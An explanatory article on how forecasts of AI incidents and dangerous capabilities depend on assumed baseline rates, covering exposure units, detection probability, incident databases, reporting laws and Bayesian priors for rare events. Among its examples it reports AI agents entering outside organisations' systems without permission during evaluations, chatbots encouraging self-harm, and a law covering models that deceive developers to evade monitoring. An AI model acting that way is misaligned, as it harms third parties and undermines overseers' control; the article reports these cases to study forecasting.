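# How forecasts of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities depend on the assumed baseline rate

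## What a baseline rate is and where forecasts use one

A baseline rate is the frequency, risk or success rate that a forecast starts from, before the forecaster accounts for any expected change. Forecasters use baseline rates to predict AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes or helps to cause harm) and to predict when AI systems will reach a dangerous level of ability. Some baseline rates come from complete records, but many are somebody's judgement.

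Suppose that a company will run one million sessions of an AI agent next year, an agent being a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Past sessions led to two incidents per million. The next version will have wider permissions, and the company expects it to cause incidents three times as often. The forecast is then

1,000,000 sessions × 2 incidents per 1,000,000 sessions × 3 = 6 incidents.

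If the company missed half of the past incidents, the true baseline was four per million and the forecast should be 12. If half of the incidents it counted were false alarms, the true baseline was one per million and the forecast should be 3. A twofold error in the baseline causes a twofold error in the forecast, however carefully the company worked out its factor of three.

### Counts, rates, probabilities and exposure

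An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for an incident to occur. In this example, the count is six and exposure is measured in sessions. For a car, exposure could be miles driven. If reported AI harms double, the count alone doesn't show why. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four possible explanations: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled.

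The probability of at least one incident in a period differs from the expected number of incidents. At two incidents per million sessions, a year with 100,000 sessions has an expected count of 0.2. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Tripling the rate triples the expected count to 0.6 but raises the chance of at least one incident to only 45%, because some of the extra incidents fall in years that already had one. When the risk is very small, tripling the rate nearly triples the probability too. The probability also depends on the length of the period. A risk of 1.5% a year is a risk of about 14% over ten years.

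Santoro points out that self-driving cars are the only AI field in which both the number of incidents and the amount of use are readily available, since operators must report crashes and the miles driven are on record. Even there, severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026).

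Elsewhere, forecasters have to choose a proxy for exposure, and the choice changes the rate. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the number of stars that users give to open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. AIUC, an AI insurance firm, divided publicly recorded incidents by what businesses spend on access to AI models. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), it reports that incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell to 8.7% of its starting value. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 other combinations of incident and usage series. But spending doesn't measure the number of sessions, and the ratio would also fall if a shrinking share of real incidents reached the public record.

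Santoro describes three possible units for a baseline rate in medicine: each output that a model generates, each decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter in which an AI system is running. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same set of injured patients gives a much lower rate per output than per encounter. Both rates are correct, but a forecaster who multiplies a baseline in one unit by exposure in the other can be off by a factor of hundreds.

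### Three baselines that AI forecasters meet

The most familiar baseline is the current incident rate, or how often the event happens now. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support over them. For 2024 they estimated about 4 million such conversations, with failures in 2.4 million. For 2025 they estimated 12 million conversations, with failures in 4 million. Failures therefore rose by two thirds, while the rate per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33, about 0.56 of its earlier value (the paper prints this last division with the numerator and denominator swapped). If the 2025 estimate is right, a forecast for 2026 that used the 2024 rate would start 1.8 times too high.

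Forecasts of misuse usually start from the no-AI baseline, the risk that would exist if AI gave no help to the people causing harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates, as a separate first step, what attackers achieve with little or no AI, and only then asks experts how much AI adds (the uplift). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same step to cyberattacks. The most discussed numbers come from biology. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) put the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% in his baseline case, and at about 1.0% if AI systems gave certain kinds of help and nobody took further precautions. The figure is a probability per year because no usable exposure count exists, since attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks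 go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not overcome this difficulty when they tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

A capability forecast needs a performance baseline, either how well people do unaided or how fast AI scores have risen so far. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, get their baseline from a control group. Other baselines come from test scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The human score was fixed,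 so the error came from the participants' estimates of AI's current ability and rate of improvement.

### Measured, derived and assumed baselines

A measured baseline comes from complete records or an experiment, such as reported crashes per million miles. A forecaster builds a derived baseline from partial data and stated assumptions, and sets an assumed baseline by judgement. Mengesha and colleagues similarly rank direct measurement first, then a combination of indirect measures, then expert opinion. They say the analyst should give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts cannot agree. They also grade a result by its weakest input, which is a sensible rule for baselines generally.

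Their chatbot rate is a derived baseline. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that share to the estimated US users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the proportion of undesired replies, which they estimated from OpenAI's own tests at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 2024 rate of 0.60 therefore restates the 60% estimate, which comes from tests on deliberately challenging conversations at one company. After allowing for error in all four totals, the team put the probability that exposure had risen while the rate fell at 58.6%, and they could not classify the trend in 31.6% of simulations.

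Righetti's estimate of 0.15% depends more on judgement. He combined case studies, interviews and comparisons with other fields in a model with six parameters, and he writes that any single assessment "relies heavily on subjective judgement". His 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, which would only just pass the stopping rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, 0.3% a year, is an assumed baseline because it is the median expert's opinion. Forecasters may have little else to use. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) reports that experts think gaps in evaluations and biological data make it harder to "set credible baselines".

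Assumed numbers do harm when people forget that they were assumed. The best-documented case comes from irrigation research. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traces two standard claims, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals, through more than 3,500 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a source that had no data or did not contain the number. The earliest primary source they found for the 40% was a projection of how much grain irrigation would have to supply in 2000. Puy and colleagues call it amplification when a claim spreads through sources that hold no evidence for it, and transmutation when citation alone turns a hedged statement into a flat fact, as when "up to 40%"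 becomes "40%". The available data are consistent with irrigation producing anywhere from 18% to 50% of crops (they tested wheat and maize) and accounting for 45% to 90% of freshwater withdrawals.

Estimates of chatbots' electricity use followed the same pattern within about two years. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours to a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a language model "likely" cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied the 0.3 watt-hours per search given in a 2009 Google blog post by ten. Of the 100 news articles the team examined, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison, and 75 gave energy figures without mentioning uncertainty or a source. *Measuring the environmental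 impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) lists later figures of 0.3 watt-hours from the research group Epoch AI and 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive. These lower figures are not conclusive, since part of the gap may reflect better hardware and one public calculator still gives 1.8 to 7 watt-hours for a short reply. But a forecast of electricity demand based on the number of requests would be ten times higher if it assumed 3 watt-hours per request instead of 0.3.

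News reports have also begun to misstate the 0.3% estimate for epidemics. Nobody had measured the yearly risk, but the median expert in the institute's study put it at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. TIME had some grounds for this, since o3 had by then met the condition, but the experts had compared two scenarios for 2028, not one year with the next. Inside Telecom's *AI Could Be Behind the Next Deadly Pandemic* omits the condition and reports that the study "revealed" that AI tools now let non-experts cause pandemics, with yearly risk estimates up fivefold to 1.5%.

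### Other terms, and what to write down first

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to get a rate for a new case. The company in the opening example could use its own earlier agent or all agents with similar permissions at other firms. These two classes may well give different baselines.

A prior is the forecaster's view of an unknown rate before new data arrive, and a posterior is the view afterwards. Suppose the company's prior is two incidents per million sessions, and it counts that estimate as equal to data from one million sessions. If it then observes six incidents in another million sessions, the posterior is eight incidents in two million sessions, or four per million.

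The intervals reported with forecasts can cover different quantities. Righetti's 0.02% to 1.4% is a range for the risk itself. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports 95% intervals, but these cover the median expert's answer. Surveying a thousand more experts who were all guessing would narrow those intervals without improving knowledge of the risk.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer, regulator or forecaster treats the risk as changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) declared that the company's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The declaration obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. It doesn't include a rate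 of attacks, so a forecaster who wants to estimate that rate still needs a baseline.

Before choosing a number, the forecaster should write down what it measures. Mengesha and colleagues use a template called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. With it, the forecaster estimates how many risk events occur per period among subjects with a given opportunity for harm. A forecast also needs a source of resolution, the record that will later show whether it was right. The table gives all five items for the company's agent and the chatbot question.

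| Item | Company's agent | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An action outside the agent's permissions that causes a loss | The chatbot encourages self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or fails to discourage them |
| Population | All customers' sessions with the new version | US users of conversational AI systems |
| Period | The next calendar year | A calendar year |
| Exposure unit | One session | One conversation in which a user seeks support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts |
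| Source of resolution | The company's incident log | No complete public source; estimates from company figures |

Forecasters most easily neglect the source of resolution, which can change the answer. An incident database built from news reports will settle a question differently from a company's log. A worrying forecast can also confirm itself by leading a company to search its log harder and find more incidents. If the company in the opening example goes on overlooking half of its incidents, a forecast of 12 real incidents and a forecast of 6 logged ones can both be correct, so the company has to say in advance which it is making.

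## Turning recorded incidents into a rate

Most forecasters of AI harm have no company log to search and begin with a public count of incidents. Such a count mixes three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × detection probability

Detection probability is the share of real incidents that end up in the record. Forecasters usually want the underlying incident rate as their baseline, and they cannot calculate it from the recorded count alone.

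Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a year with a chatbot, one conversation in 10,000 does harm, and one harmful conversation in 100 reaches a database. The database then gains 10 entries that year. If it gains 30 the next year, the number of conversations, the rate of harm or the rate of reporting may have tripled. If the forecaster knows that the number of conversations doubled, the product of the two rates must have risen by a factor of 1.5, but the count doesn't show how much each rate changed.

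A trend can be accurate even when few incidents are detected, as long as the detection probability stays the same. If one incident in 100 is recorded in each of two years, both counts are a hundredth of the true number, and the error cancels when the forecaster divides one count by the other. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than totals. If the detection probability changes between the two years, the error does not cancel, and the counts change just as they would if harm had changed.

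The identity also holds only if no incident has more than one entry and every entry describes an incident. If a database contains duplicates, the forecaster needs a fourth factor, the number of entries per incident.

### What happens to an incident before it is counted

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone must be in a position to detect the harm and must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

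The losses multiply. If 70% of cases get through each filter, about 12% get through all six. If 80% get through each filter, about 26% get through all six. A small improvement at each filter can therefore more than double the number of recorded incidents with no change in harm.

Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot in the United States that produces a shocking reply may go viral and draw a public statement from its maker. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may run for years and be replaced before anyone identifies the pattern. Company records have gaps as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a firm that counted only its automated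 alerts would have missed those.

### Two databases and what they count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are among the best-known public sources of data on AI incidents. Both group news reports under incident titles, but they collect and sort the reports differently. The table gives their contents in mid-2026, as Mengesha and colleagues recorded them.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
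|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| How cases arrive | Volunteers submit articles, legal filings and posts | A news platform supplies clusters of articles |
| Who sorts them | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Fall under hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Main counting problem | Depends on what contributors notice and submit | Articles more than four days apart can become separate incidents |

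The OECD's larger total is therefore no evidence that its monitor contains six times as many real events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 full matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. The same filtering reduced the eight matches for 2024 to one.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group of people. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. If a few of the most active contributors lost interest, the incident count could fall even if harm stayed the same.

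The AI Incident Database's editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could count the scandal as one incident or count each family's ordeal separately. Its start and end dates are unclear, so even the year is uncertain. Chatbots make counting harder because one fault can recur in thousands of conversations. In the self-harm search, the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events, almost all from two entries that described a pattern rather than a single case.

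A forecaster should also keep a dated copy of the data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's figures for past years keep changing as editors add cases. The database held 1,200 incidents on October 13, 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026, but some of the 260 added incidents may have happened in earlier years.

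The mix of incidents also changes. An MIT tracker that uses a language model to classify every entry shows the share of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rising each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. The growth rate of the whole database is therefore a poor baseline for a category such as medical software failures.

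Comparing two lists of incidents can in principle show how many incidents both miss. Suppose one list has 40 incidents, the other has 60, and 30 appear in both. The second list contains 30 of the first list's 40, or 75%. If it also contains 75% of all incidents, there were 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 in total. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to correct incomplete disease registers. It works only if cases get onto each list independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw largely on the same news, so both lack the cases that no journalist covered, and the estimate would be too low.

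### A test against mandatory crash records

Self-driving cars allow a rare check on a news-based count of incidents. Companies that test them in California must report each collision to the state within ten days and their autonomous mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these records with the AI Incident Database. The paper counts 75 self-driving incidents in the database between July 2014 and February 2025, covered by 565 media reports. The database had no such incidents in 57% of the months.

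The team compared the two sources month by month from January 2019. The database never gained more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant, so late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

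The team also used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level of incidents and their recent trend. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

That figure is somewhat unfair to the database. The paper counts 85 overlapping months (although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74), and the database had no incidents in 46 of them. The team's rules put those months in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which no month in the crash records could match because California had at least one collision every month. The phases agreed in 13 of the remaining 39 months. The sources also differ in scope, since the database includes incidents outside California and Tesla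 cars under human supervision. Even so, a forecaster who took monthly trends from the database would have learned very little about crashes.

Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its crash reports to the state then fell to near zero. Heavy coverage of the incident nevertheless made the news-based measure of risk higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the increase was not statistically significant.

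*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that experts who read the incident reports found shifts that the statistical analysis had missed. After setting aside the Tesla and out-of-state cases, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the crash records. The readers were members of the paper's own team, not outside experts, and the test was not blind. Their reading showed when more or fewer cars were on the road, which is a change in exposure, but could not show whether each car had become safer.

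### Correcting for delay and exposure

Reports about self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Incident counts for the latest months in a database are therefore too low, and a trend fitted to them can fall even when the actual rate has not.

Epidemiologists have the same trouble with recent infections and correct for it by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete reports. The vehicle team subtracted the incident date from the report date, dropped impossible lags and those above five years, and fitted a curve to the rest. The corrected count for a recent month is

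corrected count = recorded count ÷ share of reports expected by now

The team's curve is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The median delay is e^2.84, or about 17 days. The average is much longer because a few reports arrive years late. Under this curve, about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days and 82% within 180. If the database holds three incidents from 30 days ago, the corrected count is 3 ÷ 0.59, or about five.

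The correction has to use the delay between an incident and its first report, because an incident enters the count when it is first reported. A delay averaged over all articles, including follow-ups years later, would inflate the counts for recent months. Delays also change over time and differ between subjects. For deepfakes after 2021, the median was one day. The team adjusted only the latest six months of its vehicle series, although its own curve implies that 18% of reports arrive more than six months after the incident. A delay correction only moves late cases to their proper month, so it cannot recover incidents that nobody ever reports.

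The next step is to divide by exposure. California's mileage data cover December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles. The database has 39 incidents from those four years, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years, which is large relative to the average of 1.67. With so few incidents, however, a slope at least that far from zero would occur about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274).

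The paper concludes that growing deployment, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The data fit this explanation but are too limited to establish it. The 1.67 figure is also not a crash rate for any actual fleet, because the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California.

For deepfakes, the team also tried to remove the effect of media attention. It fitted a model that predicts incidents from the popularity of deepfake software, a proxy for exposure, and Google searches for "deepfake", a measure of attention. It then looked for shifts in the variation the model didn't explain. Raw incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upward as early as March 2022. The adjustment can remove too much, because a real wave of deepfake fraud also makes people search for the word, and the model would then subtract some of the harm along with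 the publicity. However, the estimated effect of attention was not statistically significant.

### Chatbots and self-harm: a rate built from user numbers

The chatbot estimate by Mengesha and colleagues is the fullest attempt to separate harm from exposure where no mandatory records exist. Their exposure total tripled from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harm rose 1.67-fold, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level.

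Both totals come from a single chain of multiplication:

exposure = US weekly users × 0.15% × number of weeks

harm = exposure × share of undesired replies

The team started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, of whom there were 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. It assumed that 18% were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million US weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. If growth was linear between the three dates, the average was about 53 million in 2024 and 157 million in 2025. Multiplying by 0.15% and by 52 weeks gives 4.1 million and 12.2 million conversations, which match the team's exposure totals to within rounding.

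The threefold rise in exposure reflects only growth in users, because Mengesha and colleagues applied the same 0.15% share to every platform and every month from January 2024. That share is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT from October 2025. Exposure would have grown 4.5-fold if the true share in 2024 was 0.10%, and 2.25-fold if it was 0.20%. A survey they cite found that twice as many US adults used chatbots for health information in December 2025 as in 2024. This is less than the threefold rise they assume for self-harm conversations, but the survey covered a much broader use and counted people rather than conversations, so it can't show whether the threefold figure is right.

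An error in the 0.15% has less effect on harm per conversation, because the percentage appears in both totals and cancels within each year. That leaves the share of undesired replies, averaged over users. The team estimates that this share fell from 60% to 8% during 2025, so the annual average of 33% combines a high share in the first seven months with a much lower one in the final quarter. A forecaster who accepts these inputs should start 2026 from 8%, because starting from the annual average would make the forecast about four times too high.

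Whether to accept these estimates depends largely on the other platforms. By late 2025 ChatGPT had only about 60% of users, and the team had no comparable figures for the rest. If the other chatbots held 40% of users from August and kept giving undesired replies 60% of the time, the average for 2025 would be about 0.44 instead of 0.33, and the starting rate for 2026 would be 0.29 instead of 0.08. The rate would still fall, but the baseline for the next forecast would be 3.6 times as high.

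The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Dividing that sixfold rise by the threefold rise in exposure suggests that harm per conversation doubled. If the forecaster counts only entries about individual people, the numbers are two and six, and harm per conversation stayed level. The team estimated that it nearly halved. These three results can all be correct if detection improved, and lawsuits and press coverage of suicides gave journalists good reason to look for cases. Incident databases also record mainly deaths and injuries, whereas the team counted replies, most of which never led to a news story.

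### An index built by an insurer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* covers more than one type of harm. Its incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic, another AI developer. Its usage index combines user numbers, daily messages, business spending and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about 20% of its starting value. Usage also outgrew incidents in the self-harm case.

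By the count identity, this ratio equals harm per use multiplied by the probability of detection. If harm per use stayed level, the probability of detection must have fallen by four fifths in two years. The report's appendix suggests that the AI Incident Database may be missing a growing share of cases, as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage. Lower detection probably explains some of the decline, but a fivefold drop would be remarkable.

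The companies' disclosures have the opposite bias. They include banned accounts and removed content, which increase when a company looks harder for abuse. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The number of actions and reports per message therefore fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. By comparison, the average yearly fall was to about 44% of the previous year's level in the composite index and to 56% in the self-harm study.

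These figures can differ without contradicting one another. The self-harm study covers one kind of failure, and its improvement comes from new versions of one company's model. The insurance index mixes lawsuits, thwarted misuse and actual harm. Its measure of usage also grows faster than the number of people at risk, because business spending rose 25-fold and newer reasoning models can use far more tokens for slightly better answers. A forecaster estimating harm per user should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the index shows.

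The ratio still falls when any single series is removed, ending between 11% and 31%, so no one series is responsible for the trend. It rises in only one combination of series, which uses company disclosures alone and has hardly any data for 2023. However, removing one series at a time does not reveal a bias that several of them share, and there are only three yearly data points.

The index comes from AIUC, an AI insurer whose staff lead the report. The report's co-authors include people at the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosures supply two of the four incident series. A falling incident rate supports the report's case that insurers can cover AI agents at a profit. The report also argues that the largest losses are growing, which gives companies a reason to buy cover. The estimate is therefore not disinterested, though these interests don't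 make it wrong, and the appendix openly describes its weak points.

Its agreement with the self-harm study is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both use ChatGPT's weekly user numbers and share a co-author, Sean McGregor. He developed the AI Incident Database and also worked on the vehicle study.

### When a new law changes the count

Governments are starting to require incident reports, which will change the probability that an incident is detected. Sidhu and colleagues set out what the main laws make reportable, and Mengesha and colleagues describe who has to report.

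| Law | Who reports | What they report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | In force |
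| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, including some deception by a model before any harm occurs | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The postponement in the first row comes from amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the new dates. After that, companies will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

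The laws also define an incident differently. California requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. The EU's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened, so the same event could add to California's count but not to the EU's.

Suppose that 1,000 real incidents happen every year and that 10% are recorded. On July 1 of the second year, a reporting requirement takes effect and raises the share to 80%. The recorded counts for the four years are 100, 450, 800 and 800. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first three years would predict 1,150 for the fourth, and might well describe the rise as an AI safety crisis, even though exposure and harm had not changed.

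The closest evidence for the size of such a jump comes from the vehicle study, where the monthly count peaked at four incidents in the news-based record and 22 in the mandatory one. Public databases may show no jump, since neither the EU nor the two states require the reports to be published. A forecast resolved by a regulator's count could then diverge from one resolved by news coverage as soon as the reporting duty begins.

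A forecaster can avoid mistaking the effect of a new reporting law for a rise in harm by starting a separate series when the reporting duty takes effect and continuing the old one. In the example, the news-based record would still show about 100 incidents in the third year, while the mandatory one would show 800. The forecaster can then multiply the earlier years' counts by eight to put them on the new scale, provided that the two sources cover the same kinds of incident and that the new reports don't themselves generate more news.

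## Estimating the rate of events seen rarely or never

A forecaster can correct an incomplete count by multiplying it, but not if the count is zero. Many of the events that most worry AI forecasters have never happened or appear in no record. Dividing zero by any amount of exposure gives a rate of zero, so a company whose agent ran 1,000 sessions without an incident would implausibly forecast none in the next billion. A record with no incidents does rule out some rates, but the forecaster needs other information to choose among the rest.

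### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose that incidents occur independently at a constant rate r per unit of exposure. The chance of seeing none in exposure T is e^(−rT). To find the rate at which a quiet record would have only a 5% chance, set this expression equal to 0.05:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ T = 2.996 ÷ T, or about 3/T

If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a company's agent completes one million sessions without an incident, the bound is three per million. The company's old baseline of two per million would still be quite plausible, since at that rate a million sessions would produce no incidents about 14% of the time. The company would need 1.5 million incident-free sessions to bring the bound down to two per million.

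If the true rate were above the bound, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and it does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower.

If the company detects only a share d of its incidents, recorded incidents occur at the rate d × r, and the chance of an empty record is e^(−drT). The same steps then give

upper bound = 3/(dT)

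If each incident has a 10% chance of being detected, one million sessions with no detected incidents only rule out rates above 30 per million. This bound grows without limit as the detection probability approaches zero, so a record with no incidents rules out nothing if nobody was looking for them. Nowcasting doesn't fix this, because it divides the number of incidents reported so far by the share of reports expected by now, and zero divided by that share is still zero.

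Both bounds also depend on the sessions being independent. If one faulty update can cause incidents in thousands of sessions at once, a million sessions contain far fewer than a million independent chances for an incident, and the forecaster should use a smaller T.

### How the prior sets the answer

A forecaster who needs a single number can combine a record of few or no events with a prior. The usual prior for a rate is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and it is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *b* units of exposure.

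The update is simple because the prior and the data have the same form. The prior density is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). If events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of k events in exposure T is proportional to r^k × e^(−rT). Multiplying the two gives r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)r), which is another gamma distribution with parameters a + k and b + T. Its mean is

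posterior mean = (a + k)/(b + T)

The company's earlier update from two to four incidents per million sessions used this formula with a = 2, b = 1, k = 6 and T = 1, with exposure measured in millions of sessions.

Two common priors differ only in a. Both set b = 0, which means the forecaster claims no earlier exposure. The table shows the results for ten years with no events, one event and ten events.

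| Events in ten years | Posterior mean with a = 0.5 | Posterior mean with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 a year | 0.10 a year |
| 1 | 0.15 a year | 0.20 a year |
| 10 | 1.05 a year | 1.10 a year |

When no events have been recorded, one forecaster expects the event once in 20 years and the other once in ten. The first forecaster uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who wants to assume little, and the second uses a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. Both priors are reasonable and the record doesn't favour either, so the estimate depends on which one the forecaster chose.

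More years without an event don't change the ratio between the two estimates. After 100 such years they are 0.005 and 0.01, still a factor of two apart. The ratio shrinks only when events occur, and with ten events the estimates differ by about 5%. The naive estimate of zero is no more neutral than either, because it amounts to setting a = 0.

The upper limits differ as well. After ten quiet years, the 95% upper limit of the posterior is 0.19 a year if a = 0.5 and 0.30 if a = 1. The second limit equals 3/T, so a forecaster who uses the rule of three to say where the rate probably lies has adopted the a = 1 prior, perhaps without knowing it.

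If only a fraction d of events is detected, the forecaster replaces the observation period T with dT. Detecting half of all events doubles the estimates for ten years without a recorded event, to 0.10 and 0.20 a year. Two reasonable priors and two reasonable assumptions about detection therefore give estimates from 0.05 to 0.20 a year from the same empty record. The same problem affects estimates of biological risk, since the event in question has few or no precedents.

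New data change the estimate much less when the prior has a large b. With a = 100 and b = 1,000, the estimate starts at 0.10 events a year and moves only to 0.099 after ten years with no events, or to 0.104 after ten years with five. Such a prior makes sense if the forecaster has the equivalent of 1,000 years of relevant data, but if the prior is overconfident, the estimate can stay nearly unchanged despite much contrary evidence. The posterior mean also leaves out the remaining uncertainty about the rate, so a forecast of future counts must use a predictive distribution that includes it.

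### Intrusions missing from the record in June 2026

In 2026 several AI developers learned that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These cases provide a rare test of how far a record with no incidents can be trusted, because it is known both when the events happened and when they were discovered.

| Intrusions | Happened | Found by | Became public |
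|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | August | September 9 |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Google, three companies entered | May | Late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August 12 | September 23 |

None of these intrusions was public at the end of June. Anthropic started looking for them on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic had overlooked a set of test sessions and found the January incident only in August. The first review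 therefore found three of the four known incidents, or at most 75% of the total.

Suppose a forecaster had used the public record on June 30 to estimate how often agents from these three developers broke into outside systems. Three developers over half a year make 1.5 company-years of exposure. The record contained no intrusions, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of two per company-year, and the prior with a = 0.5 and b = 0 gives an estimate of 0.33.

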